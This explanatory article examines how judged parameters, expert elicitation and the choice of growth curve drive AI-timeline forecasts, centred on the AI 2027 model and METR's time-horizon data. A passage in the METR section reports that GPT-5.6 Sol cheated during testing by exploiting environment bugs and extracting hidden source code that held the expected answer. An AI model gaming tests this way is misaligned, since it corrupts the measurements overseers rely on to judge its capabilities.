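# How Judged Parameters Shape the Forecasts of Simulation Models

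## Simulation forecasts and the judgements inside them

A simulation forecast is a prediction computed from a model, a set of equations describing how some part of the world changes over time. Epidemiologists build such models to project the course of an outbreak, and energy analysts to study how power systems might develop. Since about 2020, a few researchers have used them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of human work. The forecaster enters numbers, and a computer works through the equations to produce a date, a quantity or a probability.

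Parameters are the numbers that go into a model. A parameter stays fixed during one run, though the modeller may change it between runs. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ways to set one: take a value from the published literature, calibrate it (adjust it until the model's output matches observed data), or choose a theoretical value based on an assumption.

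Often a parameter has no published value and there are no data to calibrate it against. In 2025, for example, nobody had observed how capable an AI system must be to take over all of a company's programming, because no system had done it. Forecasters who needed that number had to choose one. Such a number is a judged parameter, one whose value or range someone sets by judgement because data do not settle it. Readers of the forecast will want to know how much the published date depends on judged parameters, and what the date would have been if someone else had chosen them.

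### A model small enough to work by hand

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo released AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems overtake the best human experts around the end of 2027. Alongside it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of an AI system as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

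The simpler of the two methods extends a trend in what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls the time horizon. This is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The horizon had been doubling repeatedly, and the doubling time is how long each doubling takes.

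Lifland described the forecast in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, as having two main components: the path the horizon will follow, and the horizon a system needs before it can automate coding fully. If the doubling time never changes, both fit into one line:

*T* = *d* × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

*T* is the waiting time and *d* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, so a horizon that must grow eightfold needs three doublings. This is the simple horizon model, which can be run on a pocket calculator.

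In their published inputs, Lifland and Jurkovic took the present 80% horizon, 15 minutes, from METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and put the doubling time at 4.5 months. They disagreed on the required horizon. Jurkovic's central value was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years, where a working year has 2,000 hours.

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon | 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 10 working years (20,000 hours) |
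| Multiple of 15 minutes | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Doublings needed | about 10 | about 16.3 |
| Waiting time at 4.5 months each | about 45 months | about 73 months |
| Date, counting from March 2025 | December 2028 | April 2031 |

One required horizon is 80 times the other, but the dates are only 28 months apart because that difference is only a little over six doublings. Neither required horizon was measured, and when AXRP asked Lifland about the method's limitations in 2026, he said people still "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder needs to be.

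The simple horizon model leaves out much of what Lifland and Jurkovic included in theirs. They let AI systems speed up AI research before the milestone, which brings the date closer. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones. They also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

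The research speedups make the forecast date much earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the same team about its next model, gives September 2028 as the date for the AI 2027 version with all of Lifland's parameters at their medians and no superexponential growth. The hand calculation gave April 2031. The allowance for cost and speed pushes the date later, so the speedups must bring it forward by slightly more than the 31 months between the two dates.

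### From inputs to a headline

A forecast given as a single date does not show how unsure the forecasters were about its inputs. To show that uncertainty, they have to do more than solve one equation, and they rely on judgement at nearly every stage.

Judgement first enters the forecast through the equations. The modellers chose to extrapolate METR's time horizon, to count crossing a threshold as arrival, and to represent progress as doublings. These decisions about a model's form are structural choices. A team that chose to extrapolate AI companies' revenue instead would need entirely different parameters.

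For most parameters, Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% interval, a range they judged to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. They had data on the doubling time, but the estimate depended on the period used. METR's trend gave about 7 months over 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward. They settled on a range of 2.5 to 9 months. For the required horizon, Jurkovic's range ran from 16 hours to two working years, and Lifland's from one month to 1,200 years. They gave no range for the present horizon.

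To sample from a range, a simulation needs a probability distribution over it. Lifland and Jurkovic used the lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which never goes below zero and has a long tail of high values. Its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends (the square root of their product), so the median is not a separate judgement from the ends. Lifland's interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. One month is 1/12 of a year, so the product is 100 and the median is 10 years. If he had put the upper end at 300 years and kept the same lower end and distribution, the median would have been five years.

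The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for every parameter, runs the model, records the date, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that in the simple horizon model the first draw is a doubling time of 3 months and a required horizon of 1,000 hours. The horizon must then double 12 times, which takes 36 months. A second draw of 7 months and 20 working years requires 17.3 doublings, which take 121 months. After enough draws, the dates form a distribution.

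This seemingly mechanical stage still requires a judgement about whether the parameters vary independently. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method adds up the time needed to close several gaps between test performance and real programming work. They drew the sizes of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. Correlated draws produce more runs in which everything goes quickly or everything goes slowly, which widens the spread of forecast dates.

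Forecasters usually summarise the runs with a median, which has half the runs on either side, and an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenth. For the method that extends the horizon trend, Lifland's settings gave a median of August 2027 and an interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's gave 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033. A forecaster could instead report the most frequent year, which was 2026 in Lifland's runs. It is earlier than the median because the runs include a long tail of late dates. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write. By publication that median had moved later, but nearly everyone on the team still regarded the year in the scenario's title as the most likely one or close to it.

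Finally, the forecaster may adjust the result for factors the model leaves out, such as geopolitics or the wider economy. This gives an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's had a median of 2030, and Jurkovic's had a median of 2028.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about form

Parameters and structural choices need different kinds of checking, and other fields have worked out the distinction in more detail than AI forecasting has. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of large energy models, gives the cost of a solar panel as an example of parametric uncertainty, because the model includes that number but the modeller is unsure of its value. Its example of structural uncertainty is the form of the function that describes people's preferences. Health economists make the same distinction by analogy with fitting a curve to data. In the table of terms that *The cost-per-QALY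 threshold in England* reproduces, parameter uncertainty corresponds to the margin of error on an estimate from the fit, and structural uncertainty corresponds to uncertainty about whether the curve should be a straight line.

Monte Carlo simulation deals naturally with the first kind of doubt. It can deal with the second only if the modeller writes down several forms and gives each a probability, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with the growth curve. The simulation never samples forms that nobody wrote down, and there may be many of these. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) describe modelling as partly a craft, in which different teams can produce very different models from the same data. They also cite the historian of science Naomi Oreskes's point that when a model's prediction fails, the failure does not show whether the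 input data, the equations or the code were at fault.

Saltelli and colleagues also distinguish two analyses that many modellers confuse. Uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the output spreads, given the stated uncertainty of the inputs. Lifland's interval from 2025 to 2039 is an example. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much each input contributes to that spread. Applied to Lifland's forecast, it would show how much of the fourteen years comes from doubt about the doubling time and how much from doubt about the required horizon. Ideally the uncertainty analysis comes first, because modellers must estimate the spread before they can divide it among the inputs. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a test of how robust a result is, which Saltelli and colleagues would call uncertainty analysis.

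Both analyses take the stated ranges as given, so neither can detect an error in them. If an overconfident forecaster writes down a range half as wide as it should be, the output will look too certain, and the sensitivity analysis will understate how much that parameter matters.

### Why publish a model full of guesses

Five AI models provide most of the evidence on how judged parameters behave in practice:

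- Biological anchors (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain as a yardstick, and asks when that much will be available.
- The Full Takeoff Model (2023), by Tom Davidson, keeps a computation requirement of this kind and adds the effect of AI systems automating AI research and the economy.
- GATE (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, places a similar requirement inside a model of the whole economy.
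- AI 2027's timelines model (April 2025) is Lifland and Jurkovic's.
- The AI Futures Model (December 2025), its successor, forecasts an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The developers of these models are mostly frank about where their numbers come from. AI Futures Project states that only some of the values in its model are "grounded in empirical data; the rest are intuitive guesses." *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of the Full Takeoff Model, attributes its distributions to "sampling the parameters according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". In the notes to its *direct approach interactive model*, another forecasting tool, Epoch AI calls some of the settings "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

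AI Futures Project argues that the model is still worth building because anyone with a view about the future of AI has already weighed many arguments, usually in private, and a model lets others see that weighing. A reader who thinks 10 years is too long a required horizon can enter another figure on the project's website and see how the forecast date changes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also lets readers change parameters, in a "playground" for the Full Takeoff Model. AI Futures Project adds that a quantitative model has helped it find out which arguments deserve most attention, and that new data can go straight into the model. Its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, though it does not measure this.

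The alternatives involve guesswork too. The same post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when it was about the full automation of every occupation. An expert's date is also a judgement, and it comes without the intermediate numbers that would let others see where they disagree.

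This is a good argument for publishing guesses, but it does not make them accurate, and it works better for parameters than for equations. Openness is meant to invite corrections, and Lifland credited an outside reader, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring every change in his May 2025 update to the AI 2027 model. But the largest change, which added 13 months to the horizon method's median, was to the equations for software progress, which had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research. Readers could not have fixed that error by changing only the model's parameters.

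## Where parameter values come from

The present time horizon is the input to AI 2027's horizon method that comes closest to a plain measurement, and Lifland and Jurkovic entered it without a range. But METR's researchers have to make many choices to turn test results into a horizon, and those choices matter more as AI systems approach the hardest tasks in METR's collection. People supply the values that nobody can measure, either through a formal procedure or by just writing down a number.

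### Judgement inside a measurement

METR uses about 230 tasks, which take a skilled person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. An AI system usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so the shallower the curve, the further it lies below the 50% horizon.

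Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. In a note that month, METR (2026) called the penalty a mistake and reported that fixing it had cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. For a system that succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at such lengths.

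In the note, METR also tests choices on which reasonable analysts could differ, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from early 2026. The model's 50% horizon was 12 hours. When METR counted the model as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve and so raise the horizon. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the horizon to just over 7 hours.

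The human times are uncertain too. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, it disclosed that it had measured how long people took for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The measurement therefore includes judged numbers, mostly at the long end, where the best systems now are. According to the March note, an estimated 80% of these judged times fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR still considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often shifting the horizons by a factor of two in either direction.

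Most of this has little effect on a forecast from the simple horizon model, because the model counts doublings. If each doubling takes four months, cutting the present horizon by 20% adds a third of a doubling, or a little over a month. Halving it adds four months. The effect is larger if the error also distorts the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster estimates the doubling time from two years in which the horizon doubled six times, and a correction then lowers only the latest value by 20%. The two years now contain 5.7 doublings, so the doubling time rises from 4 months to 4.2. With 16 doublings still to go, the wait grows from 64 months to 69.

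METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol involved a much larger choice about how to treat cheating, which the system did often during testing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates in June, one for each way of treating such attempts.

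| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above 11.3 hours | Months at four per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.7 | 11 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | at least 4.6 | at least 18 |

A forecaster who starts from 270 hours will therefore forecast a date 18 months earlier than one who starts from 11.3 hours, with every other input the same. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon made a difference of 28 months. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the system was not far beyond its competitors.

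### Asking experts formally

When a parameter can't be measured, a modeller can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning what experts know into probability distributions. When done properly, it sets the values before anyone runs the model, so nobody can adjust an input to get the forecast date they want. Elicitation procedures differ in detail but share most of their steps.

The organisers first choose experts, usually about five to twenty, who know different parts of the subject and don't all rely on the same evidence.

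They then define the quantity closely enough that two people who knew all the facts would give the same answer. Lifland's estimates of the required horizon show that this is harder than it sounds. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months, measured on real work against the best human programmers. For an extrapolation of METR's tasks, using METR's way of timing people, he raised this to 10 years, mainly because those tasks leave out difficulties of real projects and the people METR timed were not the best available. The two answers differ by a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, even though they come from one person with one set of beliefs. If an organiser asked ten people for "the required horizon" without saying which was meant, their answers would differ partly because they were estimating different quantities.

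Next, each expert gives percentiles, often the 5th, 50th and 95th. Organisers commonly ask for the extremes before the median, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The analyst fits a distribution to these points. A third point helps because it can show that the curve has the wrong shape. Lifland and Jurkovic describe fitting a lognormal to the two ends of each interval. One interval from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, ran from 1.7 to 58 months. A lognormal fitted to those ends has a median of 9.9 months, but FutureSearch gave a median of 18.3. No lognormal fits all three numbers, so an analyst who noticed the mismatch would have to go back to the forecasters or use another curve.

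Finally, the analyst has to combine the experts' estimates. Averaging their percentiles works badly, though it is the obvious method. Suppose one expert gives a range of 1 to 3 months and another gives 10 to 30. Averaging the ends yields 5.5 to 16.5 months, which is entirely above the first expert's range and partly below the second's. Averaging the probabilities that the two assign to each value produces a result that covers both ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of percentile averaging on 33 professional elicitation studies. In 18 of them, the combined ranges missed the true values so often that a standard statistical test rejected them as inaccurate.

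### Three procedures

The best-known elicitation procedures differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and in who does the combining.

In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the experts first make private judgements. A facilitator then shows these to the group and leads a discussion. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution. The facilitator asks that it describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal view.

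Roger Cooke's classical model combines experts' judgments mathematically instead of asking the experts to agree. The experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Each expert's weight depends on their performance on the calibration questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, meaning that data can contradict the probabilities each expert states.

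The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses elements of both approaches. Experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons, and answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically, using either equal weights or Cooke's weights.

| | SHELF | Classical model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the estimates | Yes, with a facilitator | Not required | Yes, between two private rounds |
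| Who combines | The group | A formula | A formula |
| Test against known answers | Not required | Essential | Optional |
| Main weakness | A confident speaker can sway the group | Needs good calibration questions | Experts may converge without new evidence |

Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) found little research on whether any method of eliciting expert judgments was more useful than another. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, they therefore invited 27 clinical experts to judge the same inputs to a health model in two ways.

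### How Cooke's weights work

The classical model gives each expert two scores. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how these combine into an overall score and then into a weight.

The calibration score, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy, measures whether true values fall where the expert's percentiles imply they should. If an expert states 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles honestly and well, 5% of true values should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% above the highest. Call these expected shares *p* and the observed shares *s*. For *N* questions the analyst computes

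2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

This measure is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat distribution over the span of the panel's answers, so narrower ranges score higher. The analyst multiplies the two scores.

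Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. One true value falls outside Expert A's wide ranges, and four fall outside Expert B's narrow ones.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bands, lowest to highest | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score (invented) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 73% | 27% |

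Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that the required horizon is below one working year, and B thinks there is an 80% chance. The combined estimate would be 55% with equal weights and 43.5% with Cooke's weights.

Expert B still has some influence, but the calibration score falls very quickly as more ranges miss. If six of B's ranges had missed, three on each side, instead of four, the score would have been about 0.002 and the weight below 1%. In the usual version, the analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the combined distribution the highest score, and experts below it get no weight. If the minimum fell between A's and B's scores, the answer would be A's 30%.

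### How accurate elicited values have been

In another article on the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. This is the best argument for checking experts' accuracy in some way, because these specialists were answering questions from their own fields.

It is harder to establish whether Cooke's weights improve accuracy. Modellers elicit values that nobody can observe, so analysts can rarely compare the final answers with the truth. Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the calibration questions instead. They divided each study's questions into two parts in every possible way, computed weights from one part and tested the weighted combination on the other. The studies they used ran from 2006 to March 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions.

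Cooke's weights, set with 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001. The combined score was typically about 1.4 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

However, the weighted combination's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, it was about twice as informative as the equal-weight combination, but its statistical accuracy was about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights. The results also varied a lot from panel to panel, and in one study equal weights did better no matter how the questions were divided.

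Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first questioned how the weights perform on new questions, removed one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased against his method, and gives the example of a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of heads rises to 0.68. The removed tail, on which the analyst then tests the forecast, has a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head biases the forecast equally in the other direction. The objection is sound for small sets of questions, and it is why Colson and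 Cooke hold back several at once. However, Cooke invented the method he is defending, and he and Colson complain that the computer programs used in different validation studies give inconsistent results.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested elicited expert forecasts of 2019 costs against observed costs for six energy technologies. They compared the experts' forecasts with those of simple models that extend past trends. Some of these models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative deployment doubles, and others used Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

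The simple models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC with comments by the researchers, reports that both the experts' and the models' median forecasts were too high for five of the six. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, since the sample is small, the technologies are related and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead.

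The experts' narrow ranges are consistent with retrospective reviews, which find that expert technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*). One remedy is to ask about something experts can judge better than a future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work from 2024 in which researchers asked experts only how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used data on past technologies to turn those ratings into rates of cost decline. For solar and wind technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual past costs by 83% to 100%.

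AI forecasters can use these methods only in part. They could write calibration questions about next year's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may not be good at judging how capable a system must be to replace a company's programmers. Trend models need past values to extend. METR's data provide these for the horizon systems have reached, but there are none for the horizon required to replace programmers.

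The wording of a question can also matter more than the expertise of the people answering it. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years from the median date for the full automation of every occupation, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The organisers also asked some respondents for the year in which the probability would reach a given level and others for the probability by a given year, and the second wording produced later dates. If a modeller used one of these answers as an input, the choice of question could outweigh most of the disagreement among the experts.

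### Three sets of inputs for one model

AI 2027 used a much looser procedure than any of these. Its authors and FutureSearch's forecasters wrote down values for the same model and gave their reasons, but nobody answered calibration questions. AI 2027 published the sets of values side by side without combining them, so readers can see which inputs the forecasters disagreed about.

This comparison uses the method that adds up gaps, starting from the date when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The median forecast was 2032 with FutureSearch's values, 2028 with Lifland's and 2027 with Jurkovic's. The gaps below are medians, measured in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. These differ from calendar months because, in the model, AI speeds up research along the way.

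| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

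Adding the medians shows where the forecasts differ, although the sum is not the median of the total. FutureSearch and Lifland used the same range for the RE-Bench date, so that input cannot explain why their results were four years apart. The largest difference between them is feedback, at 12.3 months, followed by the catch-all category for unknown obstacles at 9.2, complex codebases at 8, and cost and speed at 6.6. On the time horizon, the one gap with a long series of measurements behind it, FutureSearch was the most optimistic. Jurkovic's date is earlier than Lifland's partly because his gaps were smaller and partly because his 80% interval for the RE-Bench date ended in November 2026, while Lifland's ran to January 2031.

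The written reasons show that these numbers are rough estimates. For complex codebases, Lifland counted two doublings at three months each, then halved the total because he thought progress would be faster if nothing else were getting harder. FutureSearch considered this kind of estimate aggressive and thought a system might have to understand a million lines of code. For feedback, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges with the help of a language model, got 0.8 to 45 months, and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". Treating his three ranges as independent lognormal 80% intervals gives a product of 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 months instead of 6.

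FutureSearch expected problems with feedback because real organisations have many stakeholders whose preferences are hard to read and keep changing. The appendix repeats this explanation word for word under the catch-all category, so readers can't tell whether FutureSearch had a separate reason for the 14.7 months in that category or counted the same concern twice. Lifland and Jurkovic give no detailed reasons for their values there.

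These three opinions are also not independent. Jurkovic says that his reasoning on complex codebases is the same as Lifland's and that he "basically" agrees with him on cost and speed. FutureSearch's gap values pool the estimates of just two forecasters. The spread from 2027 to 2032 shows that the model's date can move by five years depending on which informed people choose its inputs, but the full range of informed opinion could be wider.

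### Inputs that depend on each other

Ranges for individual inputs don't show how the inputs vary together. Lifland and Jurkovic assume a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps they drew from lognormal distributions, but they use the same value for every pair and give no reason for choosing 0.7 in particular.

Assuming that gaps are independent affects the extremes most. If two gaps each have a 10% chance of exceeding the top of their interval, both will do so in 1% of runs if they are independent, and in nearly 5% if their correlation is 0.7. The effect grows with the number of gaps. For six quantities with equal spread, the standard deviation of their sum is 2.1 times as large at a correlation of 0.7 as at zero. A modeller who elicits careful ranges for positively correlated inputs but draws each input independently will therefore get a forecast range that is too narrow, even if every input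 range is right.

Inputs of different kinds can also depend on each other. Lifland says that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is superexponential at that point, because he finds the arguments for such growth stronger at long horizons. A user who greatly lowers only the starting horizon therefore gets a combination of values that Lifland would reject.

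Combining forecasters one input at a time causes a related problem. FutureSearch had the smallest gap for longer tasks and the largest for everything else. These estimates may reflect a coherent view that AI systems master long, tidy test tasks quickly and that more of the difficulty lies in messy real work. If an analyst draws each input from a forecaster at random, some runs will combine FutureSearch's 12.7 months for longer tasks with Jurkovic's values for the rest, for a total of 29.3 months, which is less than any forecaster's own total. Other runs will combine Lifland's 18 months with FutureSearch's remaining values, for a total of 79.9 months, which is more than any forecaster's own total. Drawing all of a run's inputs from one forecaster avoids this.

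Experts find it hard to state a correlation directly, but they can answer a conditional question. An interviewer might ask Lifland how long he would expect the complex codebases gap to take if he learned that the feedback gap had taken 45 months, the top of his range. With a correlation of 0.7, his median for complex codebases should rise from 3 months to about 10.5. If that increase seemed too large or too small to him, he would have a reason to choose a different correlation.

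## The choice of growth curve

In the simple horizon model, each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic were not sure this would hold, so they also ran their model with two other curves. In the superexponential curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the subexponential curve it takes 10% more. The choice of curve is structural, and at their central values it moves the forecast date further than their 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon does.

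### A waiting time with a ceiling

Let *d* be the time the first doubling takes, and let *a* be the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The second doubling then takes *d*(1 − *a*), the third takes *d*(1 − *a*)², and so on. The waiting time for *N* doublings is

*T* = *d* × [1 + (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² + … + (1 − *a*)^(*N* − 1)]

Call the sum in brackets *S*. Multiplying *S* by (1 − *a*) gives almost the same list of terms, except that the 1 at the start has gone and (1 − *a*)^*N* has joined the end. Subtracting this from *S* leaves *a* × *S* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, so

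*T* = *d* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*) / *a*

The term (1 − *a*)^*N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows but never reaches it, so *T* is always less than *d* / *a*, however many doublings remain. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and *a* = 0.1, the ceiling is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon would pass a month, a century and a trillion years before the end of December 2028, and the formula gives no meaningful value after that date.

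The table applies the formula to the two required horizons, with 4.5 months for the first doubling and a start of 15 minutes.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Ceiling (months) | Wait for Jurkovic's 250 hours | Wait for Lifland's 20,000 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | none | 45 | 73 | 28 |
| 5% | 90 | 36 | 51 | 15 |
| 10% (AI 2027's curve) | 45 | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| 15% | 30 | 24 | 28 | 4 |

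With Lifland's required horizon, switching from exponential growth to AI 2027's superexponential curve makes the date 36 months earlier. The choice of curve also affects how much the required horizon matters. Replacing Lifland's required horizon with Jurkovic's makes the date 28 months earlier on the exponential curve but only 8 months earlier on the superexponential one. By the sixteenth doubling on the superexponential curve, each doubling takes less than a month, so a much longer required horizon adds little time. Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month of work to 1,200 years, and moving from the lower end to the upper end delays the date by 62 months on the exponential curve and 13 months on the superexponential one.

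The first doubling time matters as much as before, because *T* is still proportional to *d*, but *a* now matters too. For Lifland's required horizon, the wait is 51 months if *a* is 0.05 and 28 months if it is 0.15. Nobody had measured *a*. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that the team's original method was crude, and that they had used 0.9 as the ratio between successive doublings because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

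The median forecast can depend heavily on the probabilities that Lifland and Jurkovic assigned to the growth curves by judgement. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential and 10% on subexponential, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10%. With every other input at Lifland's central value, the simple horizon model gives waits of 37 months for the superexponential curve, 73 for the exponential and 168 for the subexponential. The median of that mixture is 73 months, but it would fall to 37 if Lifland moved six percentage points from the exponential curve to the superexponential one. In a full simulation, the spread in the other inputs smooths out this jump, but the median still depends on the probabilities chosen.

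### Two curves through the same data

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. He pointed out that the original simulation drew most of its inputs from ranges but fixed *a* at 0.1 in every superexponential run, even though *a* was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

He also described a test by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Although a system with such a horizon could do nothing useful, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The formula explains the early peak. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds nearly 36 doublings, which would take an extra 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, the extra doublings lengthen the wait for Lifland's required horizon only from 37 months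 to 45, because the ceiling stays the same. The late median presumably came from the other runs, which had no ceiling.

titotal's most general argument was about the curve's shape. He fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One had the same form as AI 2027's curve. Its best fit had a start of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and an *a* of about 0.084, which puts the ceiling at 55 months. He called the other curve "quadexp". On that curve the number of doublings is a quadratic function of time, so they keep getting faster but the horizon is finite at every date. The two fitted the past data almost equally well. Extended to 2030, the curve with a ceiling had already reached infinity, while quadexp gave a horizon of a few months.

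titotal thought METR was right to try nothing more complex than an exponential, because it had only 11 data points to fit. He did not present quadexp as his own forecast, and he declined to give one.

He used the central value of each input and left out the random draws, which he called an approximation. Setting every input to its median may not produce the simulation's median date, so his plots are a poor guide to AI 2027's full distribution of dates. This limitation does not affect the comparison of the two fitted curves, which does not depend on the simulation.

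### Why doublings might get easier

Lifland first replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that they should ideally have accounted for uncertainty about it, but he found quadexp less plausible than their own curve if growth was going to be superexponential. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer reply that gives the team's views as of early December 2025, explains why. The team wanted a curve that reaches infinity after a finite amount of progress, which quadexp never does, and that roughly agrees with their intuitions, past data and other trends.

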